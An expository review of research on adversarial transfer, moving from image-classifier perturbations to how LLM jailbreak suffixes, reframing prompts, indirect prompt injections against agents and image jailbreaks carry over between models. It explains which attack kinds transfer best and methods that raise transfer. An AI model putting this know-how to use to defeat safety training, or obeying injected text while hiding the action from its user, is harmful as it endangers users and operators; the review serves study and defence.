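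Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many separate directions of attack two networks share. If a perturbation of a given length succeeds only if its cosine with the gradient is at least α, then at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can succeed, because the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With α = 0.15, the limit is 44. They constructed such sets of directions for each picture and counted how many fooled the source network and how many also fooled the target.

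In an experiment with two fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, the network used to craft the attack, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target, the other network. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source and only 2.24 also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

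These perturbations had a length of 5, which changes a typical pixel by about 18% of its range, so the counts would be lower for fainter attacks. Their length also helps explain why the attacks transferred. Along the direction of attack, the source model changed its answer at an average distance of 1.64. Another model typically changed its answer only 0.32 away from that point, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well past both.

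But networks trained on the same pictures don't necessarily share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60% of attacks transferred between the models. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every picture so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now distinguished the digits, but only the quadratic model could use it. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other. Transfer therefore requires models to learn the same features.

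### One perturbation for many pictures

Universal perturbations, which work across many pictures and often transfer, are further evidence of shared directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each one gradually from a set of 10,000 photographs:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to the next photograph. If the network's answer changes, move on.
3. If the answer does not change, find the smallest extra change that would change it, and add that to the perturbation.
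4. If the perturbation is now too large, shrink it back to the size limit.
5. Go through the photographs again until the perturbation changes the answers on a large enough share of them.

A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, changed GoogLeNet's answers on more than 30% of new photographs. Using a set of photographs in five different orders produced five perturbations that looked alike but had cosines of at most 0.1 with one another, so a network has many universal perturbations.

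The table shows the percentage of 50,000 new photographs for which each perturbation changed each network's answer. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
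| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

Attacks transferred best between similar networks. Those made for either VGG-16 or VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, changed the other's answers about 73% of the time, nearly as often as they changed the answers of the network they were made for. Even the lowest rate for any pair was 39.2%. These figures count any change of answer, including a change from one wrong label to another, so they are not error rates.

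Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer on each of many photographs. Most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions, which explains why one pattern can fool the same network on many pictures. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single pattern could have done much better than random noise. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed CaffeNet's answers on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length and 85% for a universal perturbation. For a perturbation to carry over to another network, the two networks' sets of directions must also overlap, as Tramèr and colleagues found on digits.

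Ilyas and colleagues suggested that universal perturbations are themselves non-robust features. Two of the earlier results fit this. GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed photographs to a few dominant labels, as it might if the perturbation contained features of those classes. The weakness was also hard to remove by training. After VGG-F had trained further on perturbed photographs, a new perturbation still changed 76.2% of its classifications, down from 93.7%, and a second round of training brought no further improvement.

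More recent work uses CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions, to build universal perturbations. Developers often reuse CLIP models inside larger systems. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) aims for a single perturbation that works across data sets, subject areas, models and tasks. At each step, it selects the most suitable models from a large pool of CLIP models, so the computation needed grows more slowly than the pool. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses only one CLIP model and aims to make other models give an answer the attacker has chosen. To keep the perturbation from overfitting that one model, it randomly rotates, resizes, shifts and flips the perturbed pictures and covers parts of them with three rectangles. The perturbation then has to rely on broad patterns, because any local detail may be hidden or out of place.

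### Whether networks are becoming more alike

If networks share features because they learn from the same world, better networks might share more of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are converging on a common statistical model of reality as they grow. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

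Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by listing each input's nearest neighbours in each model's activations and calculating the share that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision model a picture and the language model its caption. Better language models were more similar to vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

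*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Some measures give higher scores to models with more numbers per layer, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

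After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs no longer rose clearly with model quality. The correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours in any one pair of layers, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance. Better models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Both studies used ordinary pictures and captions, so neither directly tested whether models respond similarly to perturbations.

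Some of the similarity among language models comes from their design rather than from what they learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, with random weights, were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The study used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size, so the scores may be too high.

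### Shared mistakes and private blind spots

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

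In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the questions had four options, choosing at random among the three wrong ones would give 33%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model got 90.5% right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. None of these studies involved attacks on the models. Their results make shared weaknesses more plausible, but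 a question that misleads several models by accident differs from an input optimised to fool one of them.

Other experiments show that networks also differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Feather and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural picture or sound. Metamers built from a network's late layers were often unrecognisable to people, and often to other networks as well, so each network had learned to ignore some differences that other networks responded to. This is compatible with transfer, because two networks can ignore different things and still be sensitive to many of the same faint patterns. Adversarial examples exploit that excessive sensitivity, whereas metamers depend on changes that a network ignores.

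## Which jailbreak prompts work on other language models

An attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%, so attacks on language models add or replace whole pieces of text, which anyone reading the prompt can see.

Research on transfer deals mainly with two kinds of jailbreak. The first is a suffix, a mostly meaningless string of text that makes a source model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Suffixes are found by automated search, which usually needs the source model's weights. The second is a prompt in ordinary language that reframes the request, for example as fiction, a programming task or one step in a long conversation. Anyone who can chat with a model can write and test these prompts.

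### The dispute over suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) reported that suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, also worked on commercial chatbots. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage that each commercial model fulfilled.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
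|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row counts a request as fulfilled if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so it shows the results for an attacker who gets several tries. PaLM-2 also gave eight replies to each prompt, and one harmful reply was enough to count as a success. Adding Guanaco as a source raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, and almost nothing worked on Claude 2.

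Zou and colleagues suspected that the rates on GPT-3.5 were high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. This made Vicuna partly a copy of the target, and image attacks were known to transfer especially well between a model and its copies. The researchers also saw the kind of overfitting that occurs with image attacks. Success on other models rose during the first half of the search, then fell as the program kept refining the suffix on the source models.

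A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024). Angell and colleagues cite this result and say transfer is especially hard to achieve when the target has had heavy safety training or training on human preferences. In preference training, a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers.

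*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, published in 2025, then supplied evidence for the original claim. Its suffixes are designed to switch off refusal itself, and they succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 86% on GPT-4o-mini and 76% on GPT-4o. Against a model with a defence called Circuit Breakers, they succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary suffix search.

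These results are compatible. Meade and colleagues showed that an attacker can't count on a given suffix to transfer, while the other two studies showed that some suffixes do, even to models whose weights are secret. An attacker needs only one suffix that works, but to explain transfer we need to know how the suffixes that transfer differ from those that don't.

### The refusal direction

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer inside four open models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They relied on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) about how such models refuse requests.

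At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as lists of numbers called activations. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful prompts minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones.

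Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an activation has only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (5, 1) and harmless prompts average (1, 1), so the refusal direction is (4, 0). A certain harmful request has the activation (5, 2), and adding a suffix changes it to (2, 6). Ball and colleagues would then calculate three quantities:

- The request's alignment with refusal is the dot product of its activation and the refusal direction, 5 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 20.
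- The suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers this product. With the suffix the product is 2 × 4 + 6 × 0 = 8, so the push is 12.
- The sideways shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. Here the second number rises from 2 to 6, a shift of 4.

The researchers took 100 harmful questions, built 100 suffixes for each question on each model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 10,000 suffixes and 990,000 combinations per model. A larger language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time. Most of the experiment built and tested suffixes on the same model, so it measures whether a suffix works across questions (universality) rather than whether it transfers between models.

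Ball and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success when the others stay at their averages. The table converts their results into multipliers. A value of 3 means the odds triple when the quantity rises by one standard deviation, and a value below 1 means they fall. The last column covers suffixes built on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen.

| Quantity | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
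|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix's push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Request's alignment with refusal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Suffix's sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A stronger push was associated with more success in every column. Requests that the model already associated with refusal were harder to jailbreak, although the effect for Llama 3.2 alone was too small to distinguish from chance. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the suffix. The sideways shift increased success on some models and reduced it on others.

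Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less. When two requests were one standard deviation more alike, as measured by the model's activations, the odds that a suffix built for one would work on the other rose by a factor of only 1.06 to 1.9. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation, whereas the three quantities in the table and their interactions explained 19% to 69%. A suffix therefore seems to act mainly on the model's tendency to refuse and only slightly on how the model understands the topic.

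Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which has the stronger safety training, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. The push also predicted successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. So few suffixes worked in the other direction that the analysis found no reliable effects. The evidence that the push explains transfer between models, as well as universality, therefore comes from one pair of models in one direction.

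Ball and colleagues also tested whether the push causes success. They changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push, and the number of successes in 40,000 combinations rose from 552 to 855. When the search favoured the push too heavily, successes fell to about 400. This supports a causal role, but the best success rate was only 2.1%, so a suffix must need something besides the push.

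The experiment did not include reframed requests. Xu and colleagues compared activations for several kinds of jailbreak and found that, in an early layer, the successful prompts for each attack formed a separate cluster. In a deep layer, the activations for all the jailbreaks had moved to a region well away from those for ordinary harmless prompts. Different attacks may therefore have similar effects late in the model's processing, though the comparison does not show whether they all move activations away from refusal.

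### Strength and similarity

If a jailbreak works by changing a model's activations, it should transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies per input from each model, about two million in all.

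A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. They measured strength on the source model and success on the target model, and counted a success above 0.5 as a broken safeguard. One harmful reply in ten is enough for an attacker who can ask repeatedly, but a jailbreak that works once in ten tries on the source may have worked by luck.

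They measured similarity between models by their shared nearest neighbours, as Huh and colleagues had. With five harmless prompts, for example, we take each prompt and find which of the other four has the closest activation.

| Prompt | Closest prompt in model 1 | Closest prompt in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem | Song | Song |
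| Song | Poem | Cake recipe |
| Tax question | Bread recipe | Poem |

The models match on the first three rows. Each has five links and they share three, so there are 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different links in total, and their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Angell and colleagues calculated this similarity for 10,000 everyday instructions and the 100 nearest neighbours of each, using activations four-fifths of the way through each model. Two unrelated models would score about 0.005. The instructions were harmless, so two models don't count as similar merely because they refuse the same things.

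For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the probability that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They averaged the scores from both directions, with each model serving as the source in turn.

No pair of highly similar models had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had high scores. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. Some inputs may be strong enough to work on almost any model.

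The trend was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues took as a sign that the relationship strengthens with size. But only six models were that large, which makes the evidence weak. The study's 380 pairs count each combination of models twice, once per direction, although both measures are the same either way. Of the 190 distinct combinations, only 15 are among the six largest models, and three of those match one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another.

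The score also differs from a transfer rate because it shows whether an attacker can tell which jailbreaks will transfer, not how many will. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, and these were the 50 strongest on the source, the score would still be a perfect 1.

### Making two models more alike

Similar models usually have other things in common, such as a developer, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain why the same jailbreaks work on them. Angell and colleagues therefore directly changed how similar two models were, using distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They did this for three pairs from different families, with the student as the source of the attacks and the teacher as the target.

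The researchers trained the students on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the students' own earlier refusals of harmful requests, to keep the students' safeguards intact. The training data contained none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. In the pair that changed most, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of neighbours the two models had in common went from about 44% to 59%. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every threshold of strength the researchers tried. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new suffixes built on the students. Here the researchers measured average success on the target, so transfer itself improved, not only the ability to predict it.

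Distillation provides experimental evidence where there had been only a correlation. It also shows that jailbreaks can transfer without the source and target sharing safety training, because the students learned nothing about how the teachers refuse. And it supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that attacks developed on Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

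Distillation does not isolate similarity completely, because it can also change which jailbreaks are strong on the student. Those that remain strong might transfer better to any model, not only to the teacher. Testing them on an unrelated third model would help settle this. Angell and colleagues also noted that transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training, perhaps because they measured similarity at one layer while transfer depends on the whole model.

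*One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained base and found that the base model's activations predict fairly accurately which jailbreaks will transfer to a fine-tuned version. The method also worked on fine-tuned models that the researchers had not used to develop it. Someone with access only to the public base model could therefore learn a good deal about the weaknesses of a private model built on it.

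### Same data, different training run

Experiments with images suggest that networks share weaknesses because they learn from similar data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds for text. They used 25 datasets and, for each one, three models with 1 billion parameters that other researchers had pre-trained separately. The three differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models.

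The researchers collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. They compared these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt. They also checked how often a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other, and how often the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other.

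| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Reliable prompts that stay reliable (%) | Best template stays best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data | 0.984 | 75.0 | 67 |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9 | 27 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 | not given |

Sharing the data made little difference unless the two models also came from the same pre-training run. Even repeating a run with the same seed on other hardware raised the correlation only to 0.844, because tiny rounding differences produced a model with different weaknesses. These weaknesses were so distinctive that a model's run could usually be identified, out of the 75, from its responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts.

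The correlation between models that share neither data nor run is still high, at 0.779, so many jailbreaks transfer. On average, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on another model with different data and a different run. The choice of data affected how often jailbreaks worked but hardly affected which ones did. The run had its largest effect on finer details, such as which template worked with which request. An attacker who needs any working jailbreak can therefore expect one to transfer, but a ranking of attacks from one model is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

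These findings complicate but don't refute the view that shared data explain shared weaknesses. The 25 collections differ in source and filtering, but many of them probably overlap, and all the models had the same safety training. These similarities may account for much of the 0.779. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and the researchers' audit lowered the average rate of non-refusal from 53% to 28%. In the replies they labelled by hand, models from the same run still resembled each other more than models that shared only their data.

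The results also suggest that part of the link Angell and colleagues found between similarity and transfer could come from shared pre-training runs. Some of their models are successive releases, such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1, and may come from the same run.

### Which kinds of attack transfer best

Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks. They built prompts on four source models (two small open models, DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and tried them on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The transfer rate in the table is the average percentage of prompts that worked on the targets. The transfer ratio divides the rate on the target by the rate on the source, so a ratio of 1 means the prompts worked equally often on both.

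| Kind of attack | Number of attacks | Transfer rate (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by output probabilities | 1 | 43 | 0.46 |
| Human-designed reframing | 4 | 11–36 | 0.42–2.62 |
| Conversation over several turns | 1 | 31 | 0.62 |
| Prompts that another language model writes and refines | 2 | 28–30 | 0.65–1.34 |
| Small edits to the text | 2 | 4–23 | 0.42–1.32 |
| Ciphers or uncommon languages | 2 | 4–19 | 0.14–0.95 |
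| Variations on ready-made templates | 1 | 8 | 0.31 |

The attack with the highest transfer rate combines a search with ordinary text, so it isn't a pure suffix attack. Xu and colleagues think it transfers because it exploits the tendency of all language models to continue a text the way it began. Two of the reframing attacks came next, at 36% and 32%. One uses human persuasion techniques, and the other hides the request inside a harmless-looking task.

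Differences within a kind of attack were often as large as differences between kinds, and three of the seven kinds have only one attack, so the ranking of kinds is weak evidence. Ciphers transferred worst, at 4%, perhaps because a model must be able to read a cipher to be fooled by it.

The ratios can mislead because an attack that rarely works on its source can easily have a high one. The highest ratio, 2.62, belongs to a reframing attack that transferred only 11% of the time. When Xu and colleagues used it directly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the sources, it succeeded just 2.5% of the time. Prompts that failed on Claude could still work on a less protected target. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

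A method can also work on many models even if the prompts it produces don't transfer between them. The template-based attack succeeded 52% of the time on average when Xu and colleagues built new prompts for each of ten models, but only 8% of its prompts transferred. The two tests used different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. Still, an attack that is easy to repeat on each new model is dangerous even if its prompts don't transfer.

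Defenders can use transfer from strong models to weak ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* built 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open models and ran them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave unsafe replies to jailbreaks more often than to harmless prompts. The proposed safeguard has small models draft replies and checks those drafts before the large model answers.

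This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with checking the prompt alone, though the benefit varied widely between cases. An unsafe draft from the small model is a useful warning whether or not that model would have answered the harmful request without a jailbreak.

### Commercial models and public competitions

The studies that explain transfer through activations or training runs use open models, because outsiders can't see inside commercial ones. The largest model in Ball and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues' largest had 1 billion. Angell and colleagues' largest had 70 billion, but their distillation targets had at most 27 billion. No one has yet shown that the push away from refusal, the similarity of activations or the pre-training run determines which jailbreaks transfer between frontier models.

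Transfer rates on small models may not hold on other models either. The attack with the highest transfer rate in Xu and colleagues' study succeeded at least 91% of the time when they aimed it directly at each of three small open models. It never succeeded on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max, and it succeeded 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the reframing attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini.

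The best evidence on frontier models comes from public competitions, where many people attack the same systems for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that targeted AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Attack success approached 100% across a range of models, and successful attacks were highly universal and transferable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in more detail. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a file. In a jailbreak, the user makes the harmful request, but both attacks use text to get the model to do something its training should prevent. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action. In most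 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give no sign of it.

The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. These attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

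How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had first worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had first worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on most models but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus. Attacks that had first worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus.

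Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is selection. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance, then any attack that beats the most resistant model will tend to beat the others, whatever weakness it exploits. Both explanations predict the same asymmetry, so the competition's results don't show which is correct.

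Attacks that beat Opus failed on weaker models more often than they would if only the attack's strength and the model's resistance mattered. Each model might have weaknesses of its own, as Chang and colleagues found in small models, but luck could also explain the failures. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten, and on the Claude and GPT models only about half or more worked the second time. Repeating each attack many times on each model, as Chang and colleagues did, would help separate luck from real differences between models.

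The way people competed may have inflated the transfer rates. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attackers could also see the conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers usually can't.

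An attack's strategy also affected how well it transferred. Imitating a model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy in the competition. But when the researchers tried attacks on other models, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with about 30% for the three strategies that transferred best. This may be because models write their reasoning in different formats.

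## Why image jailbreaks often fail on other vision-language models

Image jailbreaks are pictures optimised to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Researchers expected them to transfer between models because attacks on image classifiers do, as do some jailbreak prompts. They nearly always work on the model they were optimised on, but most have little effect on other models.

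### How a picture reaches the language model

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, often a CLIP model, cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the connector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the prompt and produces a reply. Developers usually train a connector to link an existing encoder to an existing language model. Early-fusion models instead handle pictures and text in one shared format from the start.

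An attacker can vary a picture in far more ways than a short text. A suffix of 20 word fragments, chosen from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10^104 possible versions. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers with 256 possible values each, so it has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions. Among so many pictures, a search can easily find one that exploits only quirks of the source model.

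This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have enormous freedom, and many of them transfer. Even if each number in a 224-by-224 picture can change by at most 16 steps, there are over 10^228,000 possible perturbations.

### The 2024 failure study

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. The researchers optimised pictures against 30 of the models, one model at a time, starting from different images and using three sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

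Every picture jailbroke its source model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The pictures also worked on requests that the search had not used. But they had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

Attacking several models at once helps attacks transfer between classifiers, but it did not help here. The researchers made one image to attack each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

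Image jailbreaks transferred only between very similar models. Four models started with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random connector weights, and differed only in how much extra data they trained on. A picture built on one of them raised that model's score to about 87.5%, and raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training weakened the effect. When the source model had made three passes through its training data instead of one, the picture raised its score only from about 30% to 40%.

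The images failed completely on another closely related model. Its developers had first trained only the connector, then trained it together with the language model. Even images built using eight similar models at once failed on this model, though they worked almost perfectly on other close relatives of those eight.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested two explanations for these results. The first is that transfer depends on how the connector passes the picture to the language model. The comparison of training stages supports this, because training the connector alone first in effect gives it different starting weights. The second is that the search for a jailbreak image has too much freedom. This fits how easy it was to fool eight models at once, but the researchers offered it as a conjecture and did not test it by restricting the search. They also stressed that they had not shown that transfer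 is impossible.

### Testing the connector

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined the connector more closely and argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal activations usually can't, because each model arranges its activations differently.

Suppose two models always give the same output, but one computes it from the first of two internal numbers and the other from the second. Adding 3 to the first number raises the first model's output by 3 and leaves the second model's output unchanged. If each model instead has 4,096 internal numbers, and the second model's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, an attack on the first model's activations keeps on average about 1.2% of its strength on the second, and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

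This argument doesn't apply directly to pictures, because they are inputs. If two vision-language models responded identically to every picture, any image jailbreak would transfer perfectly. Gupta and colleagues treat pictures as similar to activations because a picture reaches the language model only after the encoder and connector have translated it. Their explanation therefore requires that models respond similarly to ordinary pictures but translate optimised ones differently.

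Their experiments give this idea some support. They built text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others, without any pictures. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so transferred text could work on the kind of model where transferred pictures had failed. They also compared how the models represented ordinary photographs. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar ones again.

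When the researchers optimised the connector's output directly, skipping the encoder and connector, the attacks did transfer. Such attacks may transfer only between related language models. In another of their experiments, optimised activations inserted at the start of a prompt mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models, but transferred between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model.

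### Shared encoders and fine-tuned copies

Many companies fine-tune a public vision-language model for their own use, so an attacker has access to a model closely related to the target. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built image jailbreaks on the public versions of two sizes of Qwen2-VL and tested them on copies with additional safety training.

The result depended on whether that training had changed the encoder. Ordinary image jailbreaks succeeded 80% to 99% of the time on the public models. They succeeded 24% to 71% of the time on copies with the original encoder, even when the connector had been trained further. They never succeeded on copies whose encoder had also been trained further.

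A shared encoder therefore helps when the rest of the model also has a common origin, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it does little on its own. Wang, Wang and colleagues then made the attack withstand small random changes to the encoder and added guiding text to the prompt, which raised success to between 87% and 99% on all the fine-tuned copies. The improved attack still transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

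### Overfitting and a jagged loss surface

Image jailbreaks can also overfit their source model, as attacks on classifiers do. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that a successful image sits in a narrow minimum of the source model's loss, where slight changes to the pixels or the model's weights make it fail. As the search went on, the image also came to depend more on fine detail and less on the broad shapes that carry most of a picture's meaning.

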